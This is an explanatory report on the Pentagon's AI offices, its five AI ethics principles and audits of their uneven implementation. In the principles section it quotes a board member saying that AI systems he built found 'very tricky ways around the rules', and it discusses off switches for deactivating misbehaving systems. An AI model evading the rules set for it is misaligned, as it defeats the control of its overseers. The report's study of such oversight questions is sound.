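# Pentagon AI offices and AI ethics: the Joint AI Center, the Chief Digital and AI Office, the five ethical principles and Task Force Lima

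## Which offices have run AI at the Pentagon, and what could each of them do?

Since 2018, the US Department of Defense (DoD), or the Pentagon, has run its work on artificial intelligence (AI) through a series of central offices. The first was the Joint AI Center (JAIC). The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) replaced it in 2022 and was renamed the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) in November 2026. The department also adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and set up Task Force Lima, a temporary team that studied generative AI in 2023 and 2024. The department's components (the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and its many commands and agencies) also run and fund their own AI projects. How much a central office can direct the components has been unclear from the start.

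The Department of Defense's summary of its 2018 AI strategy defined AI as the "ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Such tasks include recognising patterns, making predictions and driving a vehicle. Generative AI is a much narrower category, covering systems such as ChatGPT that produce new text, images or computer code on request.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense is the department's second-in-command and handles most of its daily management, including disputes between its components. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering ranks one level lower, oversees only technology, and is also the department's chief technology officer. An AI office that reports to the Deputy Secretary can take a dispute with the Army directly to someone with authority over both sides, while one that reports to the Under Secretary has to go through an extra level first.

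### Project Maven and the Joint AI Center

The idea of a central AI body came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers from companies, universities and nonprofits. In October 2016 it recommended that the department create a well-funded organisation for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. The department started with a smaller team, Project Maven. Deputy Secretary Robert Work founded it in April 2017 with a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones over Iraq and Syria were sending back more video than analysts could watch. Work wanted software that would detect and classify objects in the footage, added to existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. The under secretary for intelligence oversaw the team, but it reported directly to Work and updated him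 every month.

Google was one of Maven's contractors. Thousands of its employees signed a petition against the work, and on 1 June 2018 the company announced that it would pull out, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*. On 27 June, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the JAIC. The protest is very unlikely to have caused this decision, since officials had been discussing such a center since 2016. It also didn't deter them, as the new office was to take over Maven and start its first large projects within 90 days, according to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018).

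Officials said the department needed a central office mainly because China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI and the department's own efforts were scattered. Futurism reported that the department had about 600 AI projects and that the center was expected to cost $1.7 billion over several years, a figure from the department's request to Congress. The 2018 strategy made the JAIC its "focal point". The center was to get AI into use quickly, leaving long-range research to bodies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and to build shared data, software tools and standards that any component could use. Its remit also included planning, policy, ethics and safety.

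The first director of the Joint AI Center (JAIC) was Jack Shanahan (no relation to Patrick Shanahan), an Air Force lieutenant general who had run Project Maven. Michael Groen, a Marine Corps lieutenant general, succeeded him in 2020. In his Senate subcommittee testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Shanahan (2019) sorted the center's work into two kinds. National Mission Initiatives were problems common to several services, and the JAIC usually led them. Component Mission Initiatives belonged to a single service or agency, which stayed in charge while the JAIC helped with money, tools and advice.

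The early national projects were fairly modest. One used AI to forecast breakdowns in the Army's H-60 helicopters, partly because there was enough H-60 maintenance data to train an algorithm. Another adapted Maven's tools to help federal agencies respond to wildfires and hurricanes. A third looked for intruders in the department's computer networks. Maven itself was classed as "perception". Shanahan said openly that he wanted quick, visible successes, which he thought would give the JAIC credibility with the services.

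The JAIC needed that credibility because it had little other leverage. It answered to the department's Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy, whose main business was computer systems and networks. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described an office with oversight of almost all the military's AI, apart from projects under $15 million, which stayed with the services. Shanahan described a much weaker power. He told the senators that the JAIC would "coordinate" projects above $15 million a year but would not control their execution or funding. It would make sure that they began to share tools, follow common testing methods and manage their data properly. He did not say what would happen if a service declined, and none of the powers he listed would have let him stop its project or withhold its money. He expected the JAIC to take on a greater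 role over time, "when properly resourced".

### The merger of 2022

Kathleen Hicks, Deputy Secretary under President Biden, tried to fix this by moving the office up and making it bigger. On 8 December 2021 she signed a memorandum that created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer, with an office to support it; the initials CDAO stand for both. The new office absorbed four bodies:

- the JAIC;
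- the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists who took on urgent technical problems;
- the office of the Chief Data Officer, whose job was to make common data sets available across the department;
- the Advancing Analytics office, which ran Advana, a data platform first built for the department's comptroller.

DefenseScoop, a trade news site, also counts Project Maven among the CDAO's predecessors. The office declared itself ready for initial operation on 1 February 2022 and reached full operation that June. Its first permanent chief was Craig Martell, who came from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Radha Plumb followed him in 2024 and Douglas Matty in 2025.

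The largest change was in who the office reported to. The JAIC had started out under the Chief Information Officer, while the CDAO reported directly to Hicks, who later said she had wanted an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). However, Congress had put the Chief Data Officer under the Chief Information Officer by law, so Hicks could only "operationally" align the data officer with the CDAO, and the data officer still formally reported to the Chief Information Officer.

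A further memorandum, dated 1 February 2022, made the CDAO responsible for leading the department's strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI, and for working to remove internal obstacles to their use. The office would also provide digital infrastructure for the components, and identify proven tools and spread them more widely. This mandate was broader than the JAIC's, and leading on policy gave the CDAO real authority. But none of these functions gave it command over a service's own AI programme or budget. To influence those, it depended, much as the JAIC had, on persuasion and the backing of the person above it.

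The CDAO was also slow to get a formal charter setting out its powers. Hicks had wanted one by 1 June 2022, but two years later the charter and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s ...* (2024) examined the delay. Officials blamed the coordination needed for a department-wide policy and a staff shortage in the office that publishes such documents. More than 60 directives, memoranda and other documents still named one of the four old bodies as their owner, and the drafts would have dealt with six of those documents. The CDAO and the Chief Information Officer could not agree on what "digital infrastructure" meant, and each worried that the other's responsibilities overlapped with its own.

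The CDAO disputed part of this, saying it already had working guidance for carrying out its AI strategy. It gave the inspectors a final version, which satisfied them on that point. But the recommendation to approve the charter was still open in November 2024, almost three years after the merger. Reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary had apparently not been enough to settle who was in charge of what.

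### The move under Research and Engineering

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*, the CDAO abolished its technology directorate early in the second Trump administration. Budget documents for fiscal 2026 revealed the elimination of the directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. A CDAO official said the effect on the office's work was minimal because its other directorates had their own technical staff, but would not say where the money and people had gone. Many senior leaders and technical employees left the office in the same period.

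On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported to him, under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Feinberg said he wanted to bring AI research, engineering and deployment together. The CDAO (2025) announced the change as a way to speed up AI adoption across the department. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion".

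Jack Shanahan, by then retired, argued more bluntly that when an office loses its direct line to the top, the forces hear "This isn't a priority", whatever the intention behind the move. Other analysts feared new layers of bureaucracy between AI projects and the troops. A defence official replied that there would be no extra reviews. In early 2026 the CDAO's acting deputy chief, Andrew Mapes, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI "more prominent" and the office faster. His most concrete example was that the CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office and could put that effort into delivering software.

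Mapes was defending his own organisation, and one fewer back office is weak evidence. He and Shanahan are also largely addressing different issues. Shanahan is worried about the office's standing with the services, while Mapes is describing its workload, and an office can become more efficient and less influential at the same time. Shanahan's worry has a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. It once reported to the same Under Secretary, and senior officials complained that this "impeded its influence". Congress responded by ordering its director to report directly to the Secretary.

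Events since the move also give Mapes some support. In December 2025 the CDAO launched GenAI.mil, which offers generative AI tools to the department's whole workforce. On 12 January 2026, in a speech at a SpaceX launch site in Texas, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth put Michael in charge of six technology organisations, including the CDAO, and said Michael would report to him daily. An Under Secretary with that much access may help an AI office more than a busy Deputy Secretary would. Hegseth also named Cameron Stanley as the new CDAO, and his AI strategy of the same month gave the office seven priority projects. These steps suggest that Hegseth was not sidelining the office, but they reflect his priorities in 2026, and the next Secretary's could differ.

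Two details in DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026) suggest the opposite. Hegseth let the director of the Defense Innovation Unit keep a direct line to the Secretary inside the new structure, and there is no sign that he gave the CDAO one. He also created a "barrier removal" team that can waive any requirement not set by law when it slows AI down, a power that was not on the JAIC's or the CDAO's list of functions. He put the team under Research and Engineering and told it to take anything it could not resolve to Feinberg.

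### The Super Intelligence Office

Most recently, on 29 September 2026, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, points out that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition, in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, so plenty of ordinary software would qualify. But researchers and AI companies usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. In early December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion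 among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using the old term.

The department followed on 13 November with an announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). It uses the "Department of War" title that a 2025 executive order permits, though a formal change needs an act of Congress. Stanley called the office's new name "a clear signal" of the department's direction. The department also promised that existing programmes, calls for bids and partnerships would continue without interruption, so the SIO is essentially the CDAO under a new name.

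| | JAIC | CDAO | SIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 2018 to February 2022 | February 2022 to November 2026 | Since 13 November 2026 |
| Superior | Chief Information Officer (at its founding) | Deputy Secretary; from 14 August 2025, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Powers | Led joint AI projects; coordinated component projects above $15 million a year, without control of their execution or funding | Led strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI; provided shared infrastructure; spread proven tools | As for the CDAO |
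| Budget | $1.7 billion over several years (2018 estimate) | Over $340 million in fiscal 2024 for the technology directorate alone | No figure available |

Outsiders can, however, see less of the office than before. Before the renaming, the CDAO's website named a chief of staff, the directors of its two largest programmes and the deputies for warfighting, intelligence, business systems and policy. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by 24 November the leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes. The missing names included Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, who had directed the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence work. Palantir built the software, and its use across the military grew quickly in 2026. An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury no longer held the post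 and that several other senior jobs were empty. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the programme.

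## What do the five ethical principles say, and how were they written?

On 24 February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, which call for its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board (DIB), the outside panel that had proposed a central AI body in 2016, drafted the first version. The department's lawyers then changed some of the wording, and a few of their changes weakened the duties.

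### The board's study

The department asked the board for principles in July 2018, about a month after Google announced it would leave Project Maven. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, argued that the Google protest prompted the request, because military leaders needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more revolts. The board said the department wanted a discussion of ethics while its use of AI was still at an early stage. Both explanations could be true, and the timing makes Klare's plausible.

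Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board. Its science and technology subcommittee drafted the text with the board's staff and Heather Roff, an outside expert. Over 15 months the board consulted more than 100 experts and collected almost 200 pages of public comments, according to *AI Principles*, the report it sent to the Secretary of Defense.

The supporting volume of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* names most of the participants, who did not necessarily endorse the principles. They included the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Dario Amodei, a policy adviser from the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Klare took part, as did Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who later criticised the result.

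The military also had plenty of influence. A working group drawn from about 25 organisations met every month, and more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinised a draft. The board also held a classified "red team" session to look for weaknesses in the principles. It wrote that the officers' comments had helped it avoid "compromising mission effectiveness".

The board started with 25 draft principles, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*, and had cut them to five by its public meeting on 31 October 2019. Most of the debate there was about off switches. The draft called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaved, but did not specify who would do it. Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the board, said that the AI systems he built found "very tricky ways around the rules I try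 to put on them". He asked for a reliable way for a human to deactivate every AI system the department uses, Defense Daily (2019) reported. Schmidt proposed a compromise that would let either a human or an automatic mechanism deactivate a system. The amended principles passed "with all in favor", according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019).

The board recommended 12 actions to go with the principles. It wanted the Deputy Secretary to set up a senior committee to check that AI projects followed the principles. It wanted the JAIC to review how well the department was applying them, and to sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that low-risk tools could move quickly while riskier ones got more scrutiny. Most of the other recommendations concerned training, research and testing. The department was free to ignore all of this advice.

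### The five principles and their two wordings

A trade publication described the two lists as "just about identical" in GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. The five headings are the same, but the text in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* departs from the board's in every one of them. These are the main differences:

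| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" are responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" are responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the technology | "relevant personnel" understand the technology |
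| Reliable | "safety, security, and robustness" within a "domain of use" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" within "defined uses" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "ability to disengage or deactivate" |

The department also replaced "should" with "will" throughout, which turned the board's advice into commitments.

**Responsible.** People, not the software, must be responsible for what an AI system does. The board applied this principle to the officials who design, buy and test a system as well as the commanders and operators who use it. For example, a commander who orders troops to use an AI targeting system needs training, knowledge of how the system behaves and enough intelligence about the situation to make an informed choice.

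The department added a duty of "care" but otherwise narrowed this principle. The phrase "DoD personnel" leaves out contractors' engineers, although the board had warned that shielding suppliers from liability might encourage them to take more risks. Without the word "outcomes", people are responsible for how they use a system but no longer explicitly for the results. In combat, commanders are still accountable under the law of war. The omission probably matters more outside combat, where the board found that the department had no formal ethics framework.

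**Equitable.** Designers have to look for unintended bias in their data and software. If the Army trained AI on past promotion decisions to help choose officers, the software could repeat old favouritism. The board cited an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that favoured men, apparently because it was trained mostly on men's applications. The board avoided the word "fair" because the military wants an unfair advantage over its enemies. It also wanted some deliberate bias, such as targeting software that favours hitting combatants and sparing civilians.

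"Minimize" is a lower aim than "avoid" because it allows some unintended bias to remain. The change is smaller than it looks, though, since both versions require only "deliberate steps" and not a particular result. The department also dropped the reference to harming people, which broadened the duty to include bias that injures nobody, such as a skewed forecast of spare parts.

**Traceable** means that developers need to record where their data came from and how they built the system, and the department needs to know who has used it and for what. If software on a drone mistook a farm vehicle for a missile launcher, investigators would need those records to find out why. Small systems at the front have limited data storage, which can make the records hard to keep, and the board suggested research into that trade-off.

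The department made this principle stronger. Under the board's wording, only technical experts had to understand the technology. The department's wording is "relevant personnel", which can also include the commander who relies on the technology and the operator who runs it.

**Reliable.** Testers have to check a system against a defined use throughout its life. For example, good results from the JAIC's software for predicting breakdowns in H-60 helicopters would not show that it works on another aircraft. The board admitted that traditional tests are not enough for systems that keep learning after deployment. It also thought that testing should increase with the stakes, with much more for a system that puts lives at risk.

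Here the department replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". A robust system keeps doing its job when conditions change or an enemy tries to fool it, which an effective system may not. An image classifier could score very well on a test range and still fail when an enemy disguises its vehicles. "Safety" and "security" may cover part of this difference, but "robustness" was the better word for a military.

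**Governable.** Engineers must build in ways to detect when a system is going wrong and to stop it. Milo Medin, a board member from Google, suggested using simple conventional software, or a hardware cut-out, to block forbidden actions. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) compared this to the gear on early fighter planes that stopped the machine gun from firing when a propeller blade was in the way. The board also suggested limits on how much force a system could use, modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges.

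The department deleted "human or automated", which brought the text back close to the draft that Hillis had objected to. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* singled this out as a change that could prove contentious. The deletion removed the principle's only mention of a human but no duty, because an automatic off switch would have satisfied the board's compromise. The board had also considered whether it should be possible to disable every AI system completely. It noted that the department already has weapons that nobody can call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI "could constrain the Department".

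Jack Shanahan, then director of the JAIC, told reporters that lawyers had made most of the changes to suit the department and had kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's text. That is fair for most of the changes, but harder to accept for those affecting "outcomes" and "robustness", because the board used both words to state duties that the new text does not clearly replace.

### Legal standing and "appropriate" judgment

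Secretary of Defense Mark Esper put the principles into effect by signing a memorandum, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good, not evil* (2020). They apply to both combat and non-combat uses, including missiles and personnel software. Congress had told the official in charge of the department's AI work to help develop ethical policies, but it did not write or vote on these five principles. They are department policy, not statute, so a later Secretary could change or withdraw them with another memorandum. Deputy Secretary Hicks reaffirmed them in May 2021, after the first change of administration, according to the Department of Defense.

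The principles add to older rules. Under the law of war, a commander may not launch an attack that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military advantage, and the department reviews new weapons to ensure they are not inherently indiscriminate. These duties fall on people, whatever weapon they use. A separate policy on autonomy in weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09 of 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The board took its own phrase from this directive.

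Humans can exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" before activating a weapon, without having to approve each action. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and it regulates such weapons without banning them. Israel's Harpy, for example, is an armed drone that loiters over an area and attacks enemy radars. A commander can judge beforehand where to send it, for how long and whether civilians are nearby, then leave it to find the radar. The Harpy fits the definition even without AI. Similarly, Niewood (2019), in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, pointed out that many air-to-air missiles already find their own aimpoints after launch.

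The board wrote that humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time because of "the scale of interactions, time, and cost". Schmidt, however, told reporters that there was a line the military should not cross because doing so would violate the idea of "a human in the loop". His remark fits poorly with the report his board had just approved, unless he meant only that humans should keep overall control.

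### Criticisms and replies

Many critics thought the language was too vague. In an Associated Press story published by Fortune, *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), Suchman worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and said that "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. The board had already answered this point by quoting a 2016 statement in which US diplomats argued that no single standard could fit every weapon, because the right level of judgment depends on things like what the weapon does, how its operator can control it and how close civilians are.

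This is a good reason to keep a general principle flexible, but it doesn't explain why the board offered no firmer standards for particular kinds of weapon, such as those used near civilians. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted that the board did not try to make the directive's phrase more precise. The board could have done so in its proposed ranking of AI uses by risk.

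Another complaint was that nothing forced the department to comply with the principles. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that the department had promised to reduce bias without explaining how. The adopted text also sets no penalties and gives nobody the power to stop a project.

Shanahan replied that the JAIC had hired an AI ethicist and would work with other parts of the department on purchasing rules, technical safeguards and training. The plans were sensible, but they depended heavily on the military services' cooperation because the JAIC could not halt a service's AI project.

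The Arms Control Association asked the board to ensure human control over all weapons systems, and to have autonomous ones shut down automatically if they lost contact with their operators. The board adopted neither demand in that form. It wrote that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities", and it relied on the law of war to set limits on weapons. Michael McQuade, who led the project, said the board was as interested in non-combat systems as in weapons. Shanahan saw the principles as an advantage over rivals, and said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* that the country that applied such principles successfully would "lead in AI for many years".

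The Defense Innovation Board could fairly easily have proposed a rule against an AI-based version of Russia's "dead hand", a nuclear command system meant to allow retaliation even if an attack kills the country's leaders, but it did not. Two scholars with ties to the Air Force had proposed a similar AI-based system for the United States in August 2019. Shanahan and Robert Work, the founder of Project Maven, both said publicly that they personally opposed deploying one, and the board mentioned their opposition in a footnote. The five principles would allow the department to build such a system as long as it tested the system and could deactivate it.

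## How were the principles put into practice, and have they been followed?

The department turned the five principles into a programme called Responsible AI, with its own plan, coordinating council and online toolkit. Much of the programme is voluntary, and the plan was only about half complete in April 2026. Public evidence suggests that the department's components have followed the principles unevenly, but it covers too few systems to show how large the problem is.

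### The six tenets and the Pathway

Deputy Secretary Hicks started the programme with a memorandum on 26 May 2021 (Department of Defense, 2021). The five principles describe what AI systems and their users should be like. Hicks added six "foundational tenets", areas where the department itself had work to do.

| Tenet | What Hicks asked for |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI governance | Oversight bodies and procedures, both in each component and across the department, with clear accountability |
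| Warfighter trust | Training for troops, and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users |
| AI product and acquisition life cycle | Tools, policies and guidance for managing risk throughout the development and purchase of a system |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI written into the formal requirements that a new system has to meet |
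| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with universities, companies, other agencies and allies, and promotion of shared norms abroad |
| AI workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping staff who understand Responsible AI |

Hicks put the JAIC in charge of coordination and created a Responsible AI Working Council to help it. The council's members were officers and civilians at or near the rank of colonel, from the services, the Joint Staff and the offices responsible for law, testing, budgets, privacy and policy. People at that level can share methods and draft plans, but they usually can't commit a service's money.

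The council had 150 days, until October 2021, to write a final plan. Hicks signed it eight months late, in June 2022, after the CDAO had replaced the JAIC. The plan, called the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), divided the six tenets into 64 tasks, or lines of effort, and assigned them to particular offices. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote that the principles alone were not enough to guide development, purchasing and operations. It saw agreeing on common definitions as one of the first jobs. For example, an Army engineer and a Navy tester can't easily compare results if they mean different things by "reliable".

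The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described the division of labour in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The CDAO writes guidance and policy, and the components carry out the tasks and have to find the staff and resources for them. This makes some sense, because the Navy knows its own ships and sailors better than a central office does. But it also means that Responsible AI has to compete with everything else a component wants to pay for. Each component named or hired a Responsible AI lead, a fairly easy task that was one of the first to be finished.

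Officials presented the programme as a way to speed up the use of AI, because they expected troops to adopt a system more readily if they had good reason to trust it.

### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The CDAO released its main product, the Responsible AI Toolkit, on 14 November 2023. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023), the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, the Working Council and outside experts created it. The Toolkit is a website that takes a project team through a long series of questions and points it to more than 70 tools, such as software for finding bias in data. Most are open-source products from industry.

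Margie Palmieri, then the CDAO's deputy chief, summarized the Toolkit in three questions, according to the trade site MeriTalk: does the AI do what it is supposed to do, does it avoid doing what it isn't supposed to do, and do its users have the right training?

The core of the Toolkit is an assessment called SHIELD, after the initials of its six steps, which CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Army is developing automatic target recognition software to mark tanks in drone video. Its team might go through the steps like this:

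1. **Set foundations.** The team writes down what the software is for, how it fits with existing systems and which laws and policies apply. It uses the department's AI risk guide to judge how likely each problem is and how serious it would be. It records the main risks as short "statements of concern", such as "most of the training images show tanks in deserts".
2. **Hone operationalizations.** The team turns its concerns into things it can measure. It checks whether the images represent the places where the Army will use the software, and whether people labelled them correctly. It decides which error is worse, missing a tank or marking a civilian lorry as one, and sets limits for both. It also plans how to stop the software or go back to an earlier version, and asks whether AI is suitable for the job at all.
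3. **Improve and innovate.** Engineers add images of tanks in snow and forests, and retrain the software.
4. **Evaluate status.** Testers compare its error rates with the limits from step 2.
5. **Log for traceability.** The team records its data, test results and decisions, so that investigators can later work out why the software made a mistake.
6. **Detect via continuous monitoring.** Once the software is in use, trained operators watch for new errors, which might appear when an enemy changes its camouflage.

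The Toolkit also helps a team decide who does each task and who gives final approval. Otherwise, lawyers, engineers, testers and commanders may each assume that somebody else has dealt with a problem.

The weakness is that nothing in the process can stop a project. Brooks (2024), in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, told industry and government users that the "gates" between stages are "recommended considerations" for moving on. The Department of Defense called the Toolkit a "voluntary process" when it released it. The process can help careful teams do better work, but teams can skip it if they fall behind schedule.

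The Toolkit's developers planned to give it more force. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, wanted a version for the reviews of autonomous weapons under DoD Directive 3000.09. Senior officials conduct these reviews before a weapon enters development and again before troops receive it. Weapon developers would use the Toolkit to show that their design was consistent with the ethical principles, and the department could copy this requirement into other policies. But the tank software in the example would probably not need such a review, because a human would still choose what to attack.

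A generative AI version of the toolkit followed on 11 December 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a way to carry out earlier guidance to the department's components on the risks of generative AI, with assessments and tools for project leaders.

The original Responsible AI Toolkit has since been renamed twice. By September 2025 its CDAO home page used the name "Reliable AI Toolkit", and by August 2026 it had become the AI Assurance Toolkit. The CDAO still described it as a way to apply the ethical principles.

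A more practical problem is access to the Toolkit on classified networks. Johnson and Hanna planned versions for these networks in early 2024, but in the summer of 2025 the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. In August 2026 the CDAO's page listed access only at two security levels meant for unclassified data. Much of the military's targeting work is classified, so the teams whose mistakes could kill people may be among those least able to use the Toolkit.

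### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO's audit gives the best public view of what the components have actually done. GAO surveyed ten of them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about a single AI project, or "use case", between 12 June and 14 August 2025. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. These were the main answers, as given in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

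| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will anyone monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Does guidance establish an oversight body? | Nine had established one or begun to |
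| Does guidance establish oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps to do so |

The first answer is probably the most worrying. Contractors build what the requirements specify, so they may never build a safeguard that the requirements leave out, or it may cost a lot to add later. The answer is also fairly credible, because officials had little reason to make their own projects look bad.

The other answers are harder to interpret. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so an official who didn't know about monitoring may not have reached that decision yet. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) highlighted the six teams that had identified risks. The programme asks teams to look for risks, so the four that had identified none are a bigger concern, unless they had searched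 properly and found nothing.

The figures on oversight are better, but less impressive than they look. At least two components had set up an oversight body, or begun to, without taking steps to define its activities. An oversight body without defined activities is unlikely to catch a faulty targeting system.

None of these answers shows that a component broke a rule. Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a "department instruction", which would carry more weight. She said that people who build AI for the military understood the tenets to be important, and that most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to follow them.

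GAO warned that the results can't be generalised to the whole department. Officials counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. GAO updated its summaries of the projects until March 2026, but the survey took place before Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, so its answers can't show whether the strategy made teams more or less careful.

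Some officials described obstacles that a better checklist would not remove. The Air Force said its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). This makes the "traceable" principle very hard to follow, because the department can't document training data that a company won't disclose. Other officials told GAO they needed more access to people who understood Responsible AI.

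### The central programme

A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials said that the CDAO was unlikely to fill the rest while it was restructuring after its move under Research and Engineering. The three staff were not supervising every project alone, because the components have their own Responsible AI leads, but they were responsible for advising the whole department, overseeing the Pathway and developing the tools.

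The Working Council also stalled, and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Officials from four components said they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its Pathway tasks, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while setting up its own oversight.

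The council has met again since then, but it still has no charter defining its role or how often it should meet. In 2021, Hicks had called it an "initial" body and asked for its future role to be settled in the Pathway. GAO concluded that without a charter, the council could lapse again.

In April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, the CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished, so about 55% were finished. The department had aimed to finish 76% by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). It had missed the first target, and the deadline for the second was still five months away.

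These percentages measure paperwork and organisation much better than they measure safety. Naming a Responsible AI lead counts as one task, and so might building a testing framework that takes years. Bureaucracy Times reported that the CDAO tracked whether offices completed their tasks but had no metrics for how well Responsible AI was being implemented, even though Hicks had asked for metrics where applicable. The counts of 35 finished and 29 unfinished tasks therefore don't show whether the systems the department gave troops are safe.

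GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published the audit, too soon to tell much about its intentions. There is more reason to doubt that it will act on staffing, because its own officials had said that new hiring was unlikely.

### Earlier audits

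Auditors had been warning about similar problems for years. The department has fixed some of them, mostly those that only required publishing a document. GAO closed its recommendation to improve the department's AI strategy after the CDAO issued a new strategy for data, analytics and AI in November 2023. The Department of Defense Inspector General found in 2024 that the CDAO still lacked a formal charter. The department has since issued one, which gives the CDAO primary responsibility for overseeing policy on the development and deployment of AI.

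Purchasing and staffing have been harder. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a June report on acquisitions, found that the department needed common guidance for buying AI. Without it, each component has to work out for itself what to demand from suppliers, including how much they must reveal about their models. The Air Force's complaint in 2025 suggests that this was still a problem.

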